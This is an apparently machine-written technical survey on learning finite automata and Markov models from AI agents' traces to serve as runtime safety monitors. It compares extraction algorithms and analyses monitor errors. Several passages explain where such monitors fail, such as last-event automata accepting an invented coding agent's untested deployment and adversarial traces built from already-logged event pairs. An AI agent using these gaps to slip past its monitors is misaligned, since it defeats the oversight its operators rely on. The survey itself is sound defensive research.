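# Finite automata extracted from agent behaviour as runtime safety monitors

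## What a learned automaton is and what a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside another system, reads that system's events as they happen, and raises an alarm when something has gone wrong or soon will. Many monitors are built around a finite automaton, a model with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them as events arrive. Engineers traditionally write the automaton by hand from a specification. For more than two decades, researchers have also learned automata from recorded behaviour, first of ordinary programs and more recently of AI agents, and used them as monitors or parts of monitors.

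The study of monitors is called runtime verification. Bollig's *Runtime Verification* (2026) contrasts it with model checking, in which a tool explores, before the system runs, every execution that a model of the system allows. A monitor checks only the current execution. This gives weaker assurance but requires no model of the system, and there is often no reliable model of an agent built on a neural network.

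### A coding agent and its traces

Take a coding agent, a language model that changes a program's source code and puts the result into service. It produces four kinds of event: edit, test, review and deploy. One rule applies to it: the agent may deploy only if the tests have run since the last edit. The logs hold two different runs, each of them many times over, and both are safe:

- (edit, test, review, deploy)
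- (edit, review, edit, test, review, deploy)

The example is invented, and small enough to check every claim about it by hand.

The agent's policy is the mechanism that selects its next action based on what has happened so far. The coding agent's policy is a language model and the software around it, while a simple robot's may be a small neural network. A trace is the sequence of events recorded from one run, so the logs above contain two distinct traces. The event alphabet is the finite set of symbols that can appear in a trace, which here are the four words.

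Real agents emit messages, tool calls and sensor readings, so someone has to supply an abstraction function that maps each raw item to a symbol or an abstract state. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) use rules in order of priority. If a message calls a tool, the tool's name becomes the symbol. Otherwise, the function looks for an action tag, then for a command in a code block. If it finds neither, it combines the sender's role with the type of content. These rules produced alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols across twelve public collections of agent runs.

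In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) abstract the situation instead of the message. They choose a list of yes-or-no predicates, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen, and the list of answers is the abstract state. With *n* predicates there are at most 2ⁿ states, and the designers remove the impossible ones. The abstraction took about 200 lines of Python for household agents and about 250 for a self-driving system.

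This step deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because it limits what any downstream monitor can detect. If the symbol "test" covers both a full test suite and an empty one, no automaton over the four-word alphabet can distinguish a tested deployment from an untested one.

### Automata, Markov chains and hidden states

A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states *Q*, an initial state, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a trace if reading it from the initial state ends in an accepting state. Bollig treats this as a special case of the Moore machine, an automaton that attaches an output to every state. A Moore machine is the natural form for a monitor, which reads an event, changes state and outputs the new state's verdict.

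The automaton for the deployment rule needs three states: untested, tested and violated. It starts in untested. A test event moves it to tested, an edit moves it back to untested, and a review changes nothing. A deploy event is allowed in tested, but in untested it moves the automaton to violated, which it never leaves. The automaton stores only which of the three states it is in, however long the run.

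Learned automata often have a partial transition function, meaning that some pairs of state and symbol have no next state. In the automata of Cho and colleagues, every state accepts, so a trace fails only when it reaches an event for which the current state has no transition.

A Markov chain adds probabilities to an automaton's transitions. Each state has a fixed probability of moving to each next state, whatever path led there. The discrete-time version is abbreviated DTMC. The simplest way to learn a chain is to count how often each transition occurs. Suppose the two traces of the coding agent are equally common and let the state be the last event. A review is then followed by a deploy two times in three and by an edit one time in three, so these transitions get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Wang and Wei obtain their probabilities in the same way, apart from a small correction for transitions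 that are possible but rare in the data. In one of their household examples, 31 of the 184 recorded moves out of the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen", or 16.85%, lead to the state where the stove is on.

When the state that matters cannot be observed directly, a system can be modelled as a hidden Markov model (HMM), a Markov chain whose states can be inferred only from the observations they emit. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) uses the example of a car that may be on a dry road, on an icy patch, or off the road. The sensor recognises a dry road but reports "icy" both on ice and off the road. In the paper's model, the sequence dry, icy, icy has probability 11/20, and the probability that this sequence occurs and the car is still on the road is 9/40. Given the sequence, the car is therefore on the road with probability (9/40)/(11/20)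 = 9/22 and off it with probability 13/22, about 59%. After only dry, icy, the probability that the car is off the road is 10%.

### Safety properties and verdicts

The deployment rule is a safety property. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) describes a safety property as one which stipulates that some "bad thing" does not happen. Such properties are suitable for monitoring because any violation occurs after a finite number of steps and nothing later can repair it. Running the tests after an untested deployment, for example, does not undo the violation. A finite trace that has already broken the property in this way is called a bad prefix. A liveness property, such as "the agent eventually deploys", requires that some good thing eventually happens. No finite trace can rule this out, because the good thing could still happen later.

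A monitor in the strict sense returns one of three verdicts after each event: true, false, or a question mark for "undecided so far". It can never return true for the deployment rule, because the next deployment could always break the rule. It therefore returns a question mark after each event until a deployment breaks the rule, if that ever happens, and then it returns false.

For systems with uncertainty, a monitor should output a degree of risk rather than a yes-or-no verdict. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a function that assigns each observed trace an estimated risk between 0 and 1. The operator chooses the threshold that triggers an alarm. The paper's motivating case is an aircraft approaching a runway with ground traffic on it. The monitor has camera readings but not the vehicles' true positions,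 and it has to estimate the chance that the minimum distance will be violated during the landing.

### Why learn a monitor at all?

The deployment rule does not call for learning, because its three-state automaton takes a minute to write by hand and is exactly right. Learning becomes attractive when nobody has written down what correct behaviour looks like, which is common with language-model agents. Wang and Wei point out that conventional software has explicit specifications and fixed control logic, whereas these agents generate their plans from goals stated in ordinary language. Cho and colleagues note that agents take tens to hundreds of steps per task without anyone recording what states they pass through. Inspecting the policy itself is little help, since a neural network's weights cannot be read as a list of what the agent will do, but the agent's traces are available in the logs.

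Earlier work on computer security used the same reasoning. In *A fast automaton-based method for detecting anomalous program behaviors*, Sekar, Bendre and colleagues (2001) learned automata from the system calls (requests to the operating system) that programs make, without access to the source code. Each automaton took up a few kilobytes and needed constant time per call, so a monitor of this kind is small and fast enough to leave running permanently.

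An automaton learned from traces describes what a system does, but not which behaviour is dangerous. The three ways of using a learned automaton differ mainly in where the information about dangerous behaviour comes from.

### Three uses of a learned automaton

A deviation monitor needs only normal traces. It treats the automaton extracted from them as the definition of normal and raises an alarm when a trace leaves it. This is the oldest of the uses and the one Sekar and colleagues had in mind. Their automata also generalise, so if a program went through a loop once during training, the automaton allows the loop to run any number of times later. Without some generalisation, every run that differed from the stored ones would set off an alarm. The training traces must really be normal, because any unsafe run among them becomes part of the definition of normal. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection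 Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) lists the availability of attack-free data among the assumptions that this line of research tends to make without checking.

A risk monitor needs traces and a definition of the unsafe states. It uses a learned probabilistic model, usually a Markov chain or an HMM, to estimate the chance of a future violation, and raises an alarm when that chance exceeds a threshold. Wang and Wei assume that domain experts define the unsafe states. In one of their examples, a household agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model estimates a 0.86 probability of staying safe, which is below the operator's minimum of 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Skurka and colleagues predict only a fixed number of steps ahead. Their method also needs more than logs of observations, because they learn the model from simulated runs that record the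 true states, although the finished monitor receives only sensor readings. Someone still has to define the unsafe states for a risk monitor, but doesn't have to describe how the system reaches them.

The most demanding use is the directly learned monitor, an automaton trained to accept exactly the traces that should raise an alarm. Training it requires a procedure that can determine whether any given trace is unsafe. Van der Maas and Junges use a computation on an HMM that they assume to be known and correct. The learning algorithm queries this procedure about individual traces, proposes an automaton, and queries whether the automaton makes any mistakes. If it does, the algorithm receives a counterexample and tries again. For the icy road, with runs of at most three observations and an alarm threshold of 25%, a correct monitor raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row. That automaton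 does no probability calculations when it runs, which makes it useful on a device with little memory or time.

A deviation monitor raises an alarm when its automaton rejects a trace, whereas a directly learned monitor raises one when its automaton accepts a trace. An automaton that accepts too many traces will therefore make a deviation monitor miss some deviations and a directly learned monitor raise false alarms.

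### A deviation is not a violation

Most of the trouble with deviation monitors arises because they measure departures from recorded behaviour, while their operators care about whether the agent broke a rule. Suppose the coding agent produces (edit, test, deploy). The tests have run since the last edit, so the rule holds. But in every recorded run a review came between the test and the deployment, so an automaton that follows the records closely will raise an alarm over a deviation that is not a violation.

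Now suppose it produces (edit, review, deploy), which breaks the rule. An automaton that stores the two known traces whole will catch this at the last event. An automaton that tracks only the most recent event will not, because the known traces already include a review after an edit and a deployment after a review. The new trace therefore violates the rule without deviating from the second automaton. The extraction algorithm determines which automaton one gets, and neither algorithm has access to the rule.

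Gates and Taylor made the same complaint about network security. The field took from a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning the premise that attacks involve abnormal use of a system, and researchers came to assume the converse too, that abnormal use probably means an attack. Gates and Taylor argue that both assumptions fail on modern networks, because malicious traffic can look ordinary and plenty of odd-looking traffic is harmless. What counts as malicious also varies by site. A military site may forbid peer-to-peer file sharing that a university considers normal, so the same alarms can be useful at the military site and a nuisance at the university.

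A deviation monitor can therefore detect deviations perfectly and still be poor at detecting unsafe behaviour. Evidence that an automaton faithfully reproduces an agent's behaviour is evidence only about how well the monitor detects deviations.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm is an alarm on a safe run or a safe part of a run. A missed violation is an unsafe run on which the monitor raises no alarm or raises it too late. Four numbers summarise how often these errors happen. Suppose a monitor watches 100 runs, 10 of them unsafe, and raises an alarm on 8 of the unsafe runs and 12 of the safe ones.

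| Measure | Definition | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | share of unsafe runs that set off an alarm | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False-alarm rate | share of safe runs that set off an alarm | 12 of 90, or 13% |
| Precision | share of alarms that concern an unsafe run | 8 of 20, or 40% |

Recall is also called sensitivity or the true positive rate (Flach, 2016, *ROC Analysis*), and the false-alarm rate is also called the false positive rate. The false-alarm rate is a fraction of safe runs, while precision is a fraction of alarms, so a monitor that raises an alarm on only 13% of safe runs can still be wrong in most of its alarms.

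The fourth number is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a monitor produces a score, moving its threshold trades recall against false alarms, and the curve plots one against the other for every threshold. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on machine learning, defines the area as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here an unsafe run, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect monitor scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Because the AUROC averages over thresholds, an operator cannot tell from a good value how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use.

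Studies differ in what they count. Gates and Taylor cite an intrusion detector with 99.9% detection and 14% false alarms, but could not establish whether the percentages referred to packets or whole sessions. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, a rate per event is very different from a rate per run. Cho and colleagues use "precision" to mean the share of random or shuffled traces that their automaton rejects, which measures how strict the automaton is, not safety.

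Van der Maas and Junges call a trace unsafe when its risk exceeds the threshold, whatever has happened to the car. Their correct monitor raises an alarm after the trace dry, icy, icy, although in 9 cases out of 22 the car is still on the road. None of these nine is a false alarm by their definition, though a driver would probably call them all false alarms.

Wang and Wei report an advance warning time, the interval between when the estimated safety first drops below the threshold and the violation itself. For the coding agent, whether an alarm comes in time depends on where the monitor reads its events. An alarm can still stop a deployment if the deploy symbol appears in the log when the agent requests it, but if the symbol appears only once the new version is live, the monitor recognises the violation correctly but too late, and the run counts as a miss.

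## How an automaton is extracted from an agent's policy or traces

An agent can produce infinitely many histories, but an automaton has finitely many states, so every extraction method needs a rule for when two histories lead to the same state. The two automata built earlier from the coding agent's logs used the same two traces but different rules, and only one caught the untested deployment. An automaton allows too much if its rule merges histories that differ in a way that matters, and it rejects harmless new runs if the rule separates histories that don't really differ.

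The choice of rule depends on what one has access to. Someone with only logs must compare recorded events, while someone who can run the agent or inspect its policy network can also experiment. If the logs include variables such as a "tests passed" flag, one can compare situations directly.

### Prefix trees and merging

Passive learning works from a fixed set of traces. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes the scheme that many passive algorithms share. It starts with a prefix tree, which has one state for every distinct beginning of a trace. The coding agent's two runs both start with an edit and diverge at the second event. Their tree therefore has ten states: the start state, one shared state for the first edit, three for the rest of the short run and five for the rest of the long one. The tree accepts only the two recorded runs and their beginnings.

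Merging then makes the model more general. A merged state has the outgoing transitions of both its members, so a merge can add behaviour but never removes any. If both members have a transition on the same event but to different states, those two states must merge too, because a deterministic automaton allows only one transition per event from each state. In a worked example by von Berg and Aichernig, a single merge in a six-state tree forces further merges until only two states remain.

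Most algorithms work outwards from the start state. They keep a set of settled states, initially just the start state, and compare each state one step beyond the set with those in it. A state that is incompatible with all of them joins the set. Otherwise, the algorithm merges it with a compatible settled state. The algorithms differ mainly in how they define compatibility.

### Merging by the last event

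Cho and colleagues skip the comparison and merge all tree states that the same event leads into. The coding agent's tree has two states reached by an edit, two by a test, three by a review and two by a deployment. These collapse into four, and with the start state the automaton has five:

| State (last event) | Events that may follow |
| --- | --- |
| start | edit |
| edit | test, review |
| test | review |
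| review | edit, deploy |
| deploy | none |

This is just a list of which events may directly follow which. Its size is always the alphabet size plus one, and the algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the logs. The loop from edit to review and back allows any number of review rounds, although the logs contain at most one.

As the earlier example showed, an automaton that remembers only the last event accepts (edit, review, deploy), even though the deployment is untested. This automaton also rejects the safe run (edit, test, deploy), so it misses a violation and raises a false alarm.

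Cho and colleagues call their model an over-approximation, by which they mean an over-approximation of the recorded traces. The automaton can still be too strict relative to the agent, which may well do things that are not in the logs. They also acknowledge that an adversarial trace can pass if it uses only pairs of events already in the logs. Their full algorithm also drops transitions seen only once, but that would change nothing here because both runs occur many times.

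### Merging by what comes next

The k-Tails algorithm, published by Biermann and Feldman in 1972, treats two states in the tree as the same if the same sequences of up to *k* events follow them, regardless of which events led to them.

With *k* = 1, the state after (edit, review) merges with the start state, since only an edit follows either. The reviews that come after a test merge with each other, since a deployment follows both. After the forced merges, this automaton has five states, as many as the last-event automaton learned from the same logs, but it keeps the review before testing separate from the review after it. It therefore rejects (edit, review, deploy), a violation that the last-event automaton accepts. It still raises a false alarm on (edit, test, deploy).

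With *k* = 2 the automaton grows to seven states and the loop disappears, so it again accepts only the two recorded runs. The number of states is also sensitive to *k* in real logs, on a larger scale. Cho and colleagues got 25 states with *k* = 1 and 1,544 with *k* = 2 from a collection of desktop-computer runs.

RPNI (regular positive and negative inference) needs some traces that the automaton should accept and some that it should reject. It makes the first merge it finds that does not put a good trace and a bad one in the same state. Suppose someone adds a single labelled violation, (edit, review, deploy), to the coding agent's logs. RPNI first merges the start, edit and early review states. It can't merge the state after a test with them, because a deployment would then be both allowed and forbidden. The resulting automaton has three states, which are recognisably the untested, tested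 and violated states of the handwritten monitor. It also accepts (edit, test, deploy), so that trace no longer raises a false alarm.

Some transitions are still missing or wrong. The automaton has no transition for an edit directly after a successful test, because no trace contains one, and RPNI happens to return the automaton to "untested" after a successful deployment. Even so, one labelled violation improved this monitor more than any number of extra copies of the safe runs could have.

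Agent logs rarely come with such labels. No merge can contradict a set of purely positive examples, so the greedy RPNI procedure that von Berg and Aichernig describe would merge everything into one state that accepts every trace. A monitor built from that automaton would never raise an alarm. EDSM, a relative of RPNI that ranks candidate merges by how much evidence supports them, produced this one-state result when Cho and colleagues gave it only positive traces. Their own implementation of RPNI treated merges as unsafe without negative examples and left nearly complete prefix trees with up to 63,897 states, though it also hit a two-minute time limit on most collections. A monitor built from such a tree would flag too much behaviour as new, because it accepts little beyond the logged traces.

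### Alergia and statistical compatibility

Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina introduced in 1994, learns a probabilistic automaton from frequencies, so it needs no negative examples. It merges two states if their recorded futures could plausibly come from the same distribution. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) describes a version that merges two states only if they have the same label, their next-event frequencies are close enough, and every pair of corresponding successors meets the same conditions, all the way down the tree.

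"Close enough" depends on the amount of data. If an event follows state *u* with frequency *f_u* in *n_u* visits, and state *v* with frequency *f_v* in *n_v* visits, the usual test allows a merge when

|*f_u* − *f_v*| ≤ √(½ ln(2/η)) · (1/√*n_u* + 1/√*n_v*).

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability. The parameter η sets the strictness, and at η = 0.05 the square root is about 1.36.

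In the coding agent's logs, an edit always follows the review before testing, and a deployment always follows the review after testing in the short run. The frequencies of these next actions therefore differ by 1 between the two reviews, the largest possible difference. If the logs contain each run five times, the tolerance is 1.36 × 2/√5, or about 1.21, so even this difference is attributed to chance. The two reviews end up in one state, and the automaton allows the untested deployment. With 100 copies of each run, the tolerance falls to 0.27, the reviews stay in separate states, and the automaton rejects the untested deployment.

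So Alergia tends to allow too much when data are scarce, and it splits states more finely as data accumulate. Cho and colleagues saw this finer splitting on 7,735 recorded phone-navigation runs, where Alergia produced 24 states and last-event merging produced 7. Tuning parameters are easy to misread when comparing papers, because a smaller η leads to more merging in the formula above, while a larger ε leads to more merging in the variant that *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) describes.

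Von Berg and Aichernig show that excessive merging can erase information about a fault. They simulated a faulty car alarm that fails 10% of the time to register someone closing the door of a locked car. From 200 random traces of 10 to 20 steps, a version of Alergia learned a model with one state too few. A refined version made only one mistake, but it merged the faulty armed state with the healthy one, so the model held less information about how to reproduce the fault. Another algorithm, designed to tolerate mislabelled data, learned a perfect model of the alarm without the fault. These results are good by ordinary standards but worrying for a safety monitor, because rare misbehaviour looks a lot like noise.

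Alergia checks each pair of states separately. The automata-learning package described in *FlexFringe* (2022) also offers a likelihood-ratio test, which improves on this by evaluating a merge together with all the further merges it forces. Adding knowledge by hand can also improve the test. Von Berg and Aichernig, for example, forbade merges between states in which the car's doors or locks were in different positions.

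*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the test to compare failure rates. Its traces come from language-model agents and carry a final label of success or failure. The risk at each node of the prefix tree is the share of visits after which the run failed within a chosen number of steps. Two nodes may merge if their risks pass the Hoeffding test and the same holds after every event they have in common. A node compatible with several existing states joins the one whose risk is closest. The algorithm sends every missing transition to an extra state that the run never leaves, and estimates each state's final risk from a separate set of runs.

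Histories with similar likely outcomes can share a state even if the agent does quite different things next. That suits a risk monitor, but it makes the automaton a poor definition of normal behaviour. A node without data passes the merge test automatically, so the procedure tends to merge nodes where the logs contain little data.

### Learning by queries

Logs have gaps that no merging rule can fill. For example, the coding agent's logs do not show whether it ever deploys straight after a test. Active learning fills such gaps with experiments. The classic algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. Like the directly learned monitor, it uses membership queries about single traces and equivalence queries about a whole proposed automaton, which return a counterexample if the automaton is wrong.

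L* keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Each cell records whether the history followed by the continuation belongs to the set. Histories with identical rows count as the same state until a new continuation gives them different rows. Before proposing an automaton, the algorithm extends the table until it is closed and consistent. The table is closed if adding one event to a listed history never produces a new kind of row. It is consistent if histories with identical rows still have identical rows after the same next event.

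Let the target be the set of traces that obey the deployment rule. At first the only column is the empty continuation, so the table separates only traces that obey the rule from traces that break it. The first proposal has two states and treats every deployment as a violation. The equivalence query returns (test, deploy) as a counterexample. To account for it, L* adds "deploy" as a column:

| History | Nothing further | Then deploy |
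| --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | allowed | violation |
| test | allowed | allowed |
| deploy | violation | violation |

Every longer history repeats one of these rows; (test, edit), for example, has the same row as the empty history. The three rows are the untested, tested and violated states, and the second equivalence query finds no error. If all answers are correct, L* finds the smallest correct automaton, and the number of queries it needs grows polynomially with the size of the automaton and the length of the counterexamples.

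Answers to these queries can be hard to get. Van der Maas and Junges can compute them for their directly learned monitor because they assume a known HMM. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) note in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* that methods based on L* assume an oracle that can supply the answers. If we can only run and observe an agent, answering a membership query means resetting the agent, recreating the situation and watching what it does. If the agent chooses its actions partly at random, one run does not settle whether it *could* have produced a given trace.

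No finite set of tests can answer an exact equivalence query in general, because there are infinitely many traces and the agent might behave differently on the next one. A finite set is enough in principle if the agent's number of states has a known upper limit, but nobody has such a limit for a language model. Even with one, the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of states that the proposed automaton might be missing.

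In practice, testing replaces the equivalence query. The learner runs many traces through both the agent and the automaton, and uses any mismatch as the counterexample. If 300 random traces show no mismatch, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of traces *drawn in the same way* would show one. Such a test can easily miss behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions, so the automaton may accept behaviour the agent never produces or reject behaviour it does produce.

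Newer algorithms have moved closer to state merging. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) describes an algorithm that stores observations in a prefix tree and, like a passive learner, checks whether two of its states could merge. It then uses membership queries to look for a continuation that separates them. With a live agent, this seems the natural way to use existing logs, since the learner runs experiments only where the logs are inconclusive.

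### Extraction from recurrent policy networks

Many learned controllers use a recurrent neural network, which passes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state serves the same purpose as an automaton's state but can take infinitely many values, so extraction has to reduce these to a finite number of states.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2019) extracted automata from recurrent policy networks by rounding the hidden state. They added a layer that forces each number in the hidden state to one of a few levels, so the network's memory has only finitely many possible values. They called the result a Moore machine network. It can be turned into an ordinary Moore machine by recording which rounded state follows which. Two histories lead to the same state of the machine if their hidden states round to the same values.

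A year earlier, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had applied L* to recurrent networks. Membership queries are easy to run on a network, since one only has to feed it a sequence and read the output. For equivalence queries, they compared the proposed automaton with a coarse partition of the network's hidden states and refined the partition where it was wrong. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019) applies the approach to probabilities. Since rows of the table can't then be expected to match exactly, the algorithm groups histories whose rows agree within a tolerance. It can also stop at a time or size limit before the table is closed and consistent, which makes it usable on large problems but gives up the guarantee.

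Shehab and colleagues extract an automaton from the policy's action probabilities. They assume that the agent's goal has the form of a reward machine, an automaton that assigns rewards as the task advances. In their running example, an agent patrols four rooms in a fixed order. In the same cell, it may head for room B or room C depending on where it has already been. If two histories lead to different action probabilities in the same place, they must correspond to different states of the machine. The method collects all such pairs and uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine that assigns the two histories in each pair to different states.

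The method works without negative examples because the policy provides the evidence against merging. The paper proves that it recovers the true machine, up to differences that never affect behaviour, if it has the action probabilities for all histories up to a sufficient length. The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally in a known environment. Logs can only approximate the probabilities, and the paper does not establish how many runs that would take.

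### How closely a small controller matches its network

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test of extraction from policy networks. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an environment with states that the agent cannot see directly, actions that change the state with certain probabilities, and rewards. The team trained a recurrent policy for each of seven such environments, with up to 520,000 states, and recorded over a million steps of each policy's observations and actions. From these records they extracted a finite-state controller, which has a few memory nodes and, for each node and observation, gives the probabilities of the next action and the next node.

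Two methods produced the controllers. The first was Alergia with a χ² test instead of Hoeffding's bound, a change that separates states more sharply and produces somewhat larger controllers. The second was a new method called SIG, for "self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network". SIG trains a second network to imitate the recorded actions, but this network can carry only a choice among a fixed number of nodes from one step to the next. During training the choice is a blend of several nodes, so that the usual gradient methods work, and it becomes sharper as training goes on. After training, the controller is built by feeding in every combination of node and observation and recording the resulting probabilities.

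SIG is meant to address three weaknesses that Hudák and colleagues see in the rounding approach. First, rounding each number separately makes the count of possible states grow exponentially, so ten numbers with three levels each give 59,049 states. Second, the approach allows no randomness in the memory. Third, rounding has no useful gradient, so training has to rely on a biased substitute for it.

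Because the environments were known exactly, a model checker could compute each controller's true value, meaning its expected reward or its probability of reaching the goal. The network's value is an estimate from simulations. Higher is better throughout, and the figures average the middle half of ten training runs:

| Environment | Neural policy | Alergia controller (nodes) | SIG controller (nodes) |
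| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| maze-10 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| rocks-16 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| network-3-8-20 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 (3) |
| network-5-10-8 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| intercept-16 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) |
| evade-n17 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

The Alergia controllers were at most about 10% worse than the networks and the SIG controllers at most about 5%, a small loss for three memory nodes. The controllers matched the networks less closely when one policy had to handle a whole family of environments. In an obstacle-avoidance task, the gap widened as the neural policy improved. An imitating network with continuous memory instead of a few nodes matched the original policy, so the shortage of memory had caused the gap.

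These numbers are weak evidence of how well the controllers would work as monitors. Hudák and colleagues measured closeness by value and did not report how often the controller and network choose the same action. Two policies can earn the same reward through different actions, and a deviation monitor would raise an alarm wherever the actions differ. The guarantee also applies only to the controller, which is enough in the study because the controller replaces the network. If the network keeps control and the controller only monitors it, a proof that the controller is safe does not show that the network is.

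### Predicates and counted transitions

All these methods take the alphabet as given or learn it for prediction. Predicate abstraction instead builds safety knowledge into the states. *ProbGuard* (Wang et al.) treats two moments in a run as the same state exactly when all the experts' yes-or-no predicates have the same values at both. It therefore needs no state merging and learns the Markov chain by counting transitions.

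Raw counts give probability zero to anything that the logs happen not to contain. Wang and colleagues therefore add a small constant α to the count of every transition that their domain rules consider possible. If state *i* has *n_i* recorded exits, *n_ij* of them to state *j*, and *k_i* possible successors, the estimate is

*p_ij* = (*n_ij* + α) / (*n_i* + α*k_i*).

Suppose the coding agent's logs contain ten tests, each followed by a review, and any of the four events could follow a test. With α = 1, a review gets probability 11/14 and each of the other events gets 1/14, so deploying straight after a test is now unlikely instead of impossible. Transitions that the rules exclude stay at zero, so a crashed car, for example, still cannot reach its destination. However, if the step into an unsafe state never occurs in the logs, its estimated probability comes entirely from α and the number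 of possible successors, and so from a designer's choice.

The other weakness is that someone has to choose the predicates and can miss one that matters. One of the paper's safety rules forbids a household agent from leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Unless someone thinks to add elapsed time, a chain that records only the stove and the agent's location treats the first and ninth minutes of absence as the same state, and its risk estimate is an average over both.

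*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) learns the predicates instead. The software records selected variables at every tool call and generates candidate predicates from them, such as "more than five iterations" or "tests passed". It then builds a decision tree whose leaves are the abstract states. At each branch it picks the predicate with the highest information gain, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about the agent's next action.

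In the coding agent's logs, the agent deploys after two out of three reviews and edits after the third, so the uncertainty about its next action is 0.92 bits. If the snapshots include a flag for whether the tests have run since the last edit, splitting on it gains the full 0.92 bits, because the agent always deploys after a review with the flag set and always edits after a review without it. Splitting on the flag recovers the distinction that last-event merging lost, without anyone having to state the rule. This works only because the agent behaves differently in the two cases. If the agent acts the same way in a safe situation and a dangerous one, the gain is zero and the tree does not separate them.

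The software then counts transitions between the leaves to build a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with a choice of action (here, of tool) in each state. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Koohestani and colleagues do not smooth the counts, so any unseen transition has probability zero. A model checker computes bounds on the probability of success or failure across all the ways the agent might choose tools.

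The second half of the design uses counterexamples to refine the tree. If the model checker finds a path to a violation, the software looks for it in the recorded traces. If no recorded run supports the path, the software attributes it to an overly coarse state and splits that state with another predicate. The older technique this borrows from instead treats a counterexample as spurious if the real system cannot produce it. A real route to failure that has not happened yet would also be missing from the traces, and splitting the state to remove it would lower a risk monitor's estimate just where a warning might be useful. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guarantee about unobserved behaviour.

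The January 2026 version includes only the first half, with refinement still to come. The team tested the prototype on a simple agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 normal traces and 1,000 with injected anomalies. It detected runs with an abnormal length or ratio of reads to writes, but produced many false positives for the ratio. The paper attributes these to abstract states that cover too much, which refinement is supposed to fix.

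### The methods compared

The guarantees below hold only under the conditions stated, and none of them covers behaviour that the abstraction function has already hidden.

| Method | Data needed | Guarantee | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix tree | Traces | Accepts exactly the recorded runs and their beginnings | Rejects harmless new runs |
| Last-event merging | Traces | Accepts all recorded runs if no transitions are dropped; one state per event plus the start | Allows violations that depend on earlier events; rejects unseen pairs |
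| k-Tails | Traces and a choice of *k* | Accepts all recorded runs | Too loose for small *k*, too strict for large *k* |
| RPNI | Traces labelled good and bad | Agrees with every label | Without bad traces, merges everything or almost nothing |
| Alergia | Many traces | Converges to the true finite model, if there is one | Too loose with few traces; many states with a lot of data |
| L* | Answers to membership and equivalence queries | Smallest correct automaton if the answers are exact | With testing, misses differences that no test exposes |
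| Reward-machine extraction | Exact action probabilities of an optimal policy | True machine, up to differences that never affect behaviour | Merges histories that differ only beyond the depth examined |
| SIG | Observations and actions sampled from a policy network | None on matching the network | Departs from the network where a few nodes are too little memory |
| Expert predicates with counts | Logged variables and expert predicates | Probabilities improve with data if the states capture everything relevant | Averages over situations that the predicates do not separate |
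| TriCEGAR | Logged variables | A property proved of the model holds for the recorded runs | False alarms from coarse states; no probability for unseen outcomes |

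## Theory: which properties a monitor can decide

A monitor receives only the events so far, but a property concerns the whole run, including future events. If no finite observation can settle a property, even a perfect automaton cannot help a monitor decide it. What a monitor can conclude also depends on what its designers may assume about the agent and how much of the agent's behaviour reaches the monitor.

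### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

The theory treats every run as infinite because a monitor usually cannot determine whether another event will follow. A property is then the set of infinite traces that satisfy it. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) argue for keeping this view in monitoring because the behaviour is infinite and only the observation is finite. A run that ends can be treated as infinite by appending a "done" symbol and repeating it forever.

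For a property *L* and a finite trace *u*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, define three kinds of prefix:

- *u* is good if every infinite continuation of *u* belongs to *L*.
- *u* is bad if no infinite continuation of *u* belongs to *L*.
- *u* is ugly if no finite extension of *u* is good or bad.

A three-valued monitor returns true after a good prefix, false after a bad one and a question mark otherwise. Later events can change some question marks. For example, after a single edit by the coding agent, the verdict on the deployment rule is a question mark, but an immediate deployment would change it to false. After an ugly prefix, the question mark is permanent.

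The deployment rule is a safety property, so every violation shows up in a bad prefix, which here ends at the first untested deployment.

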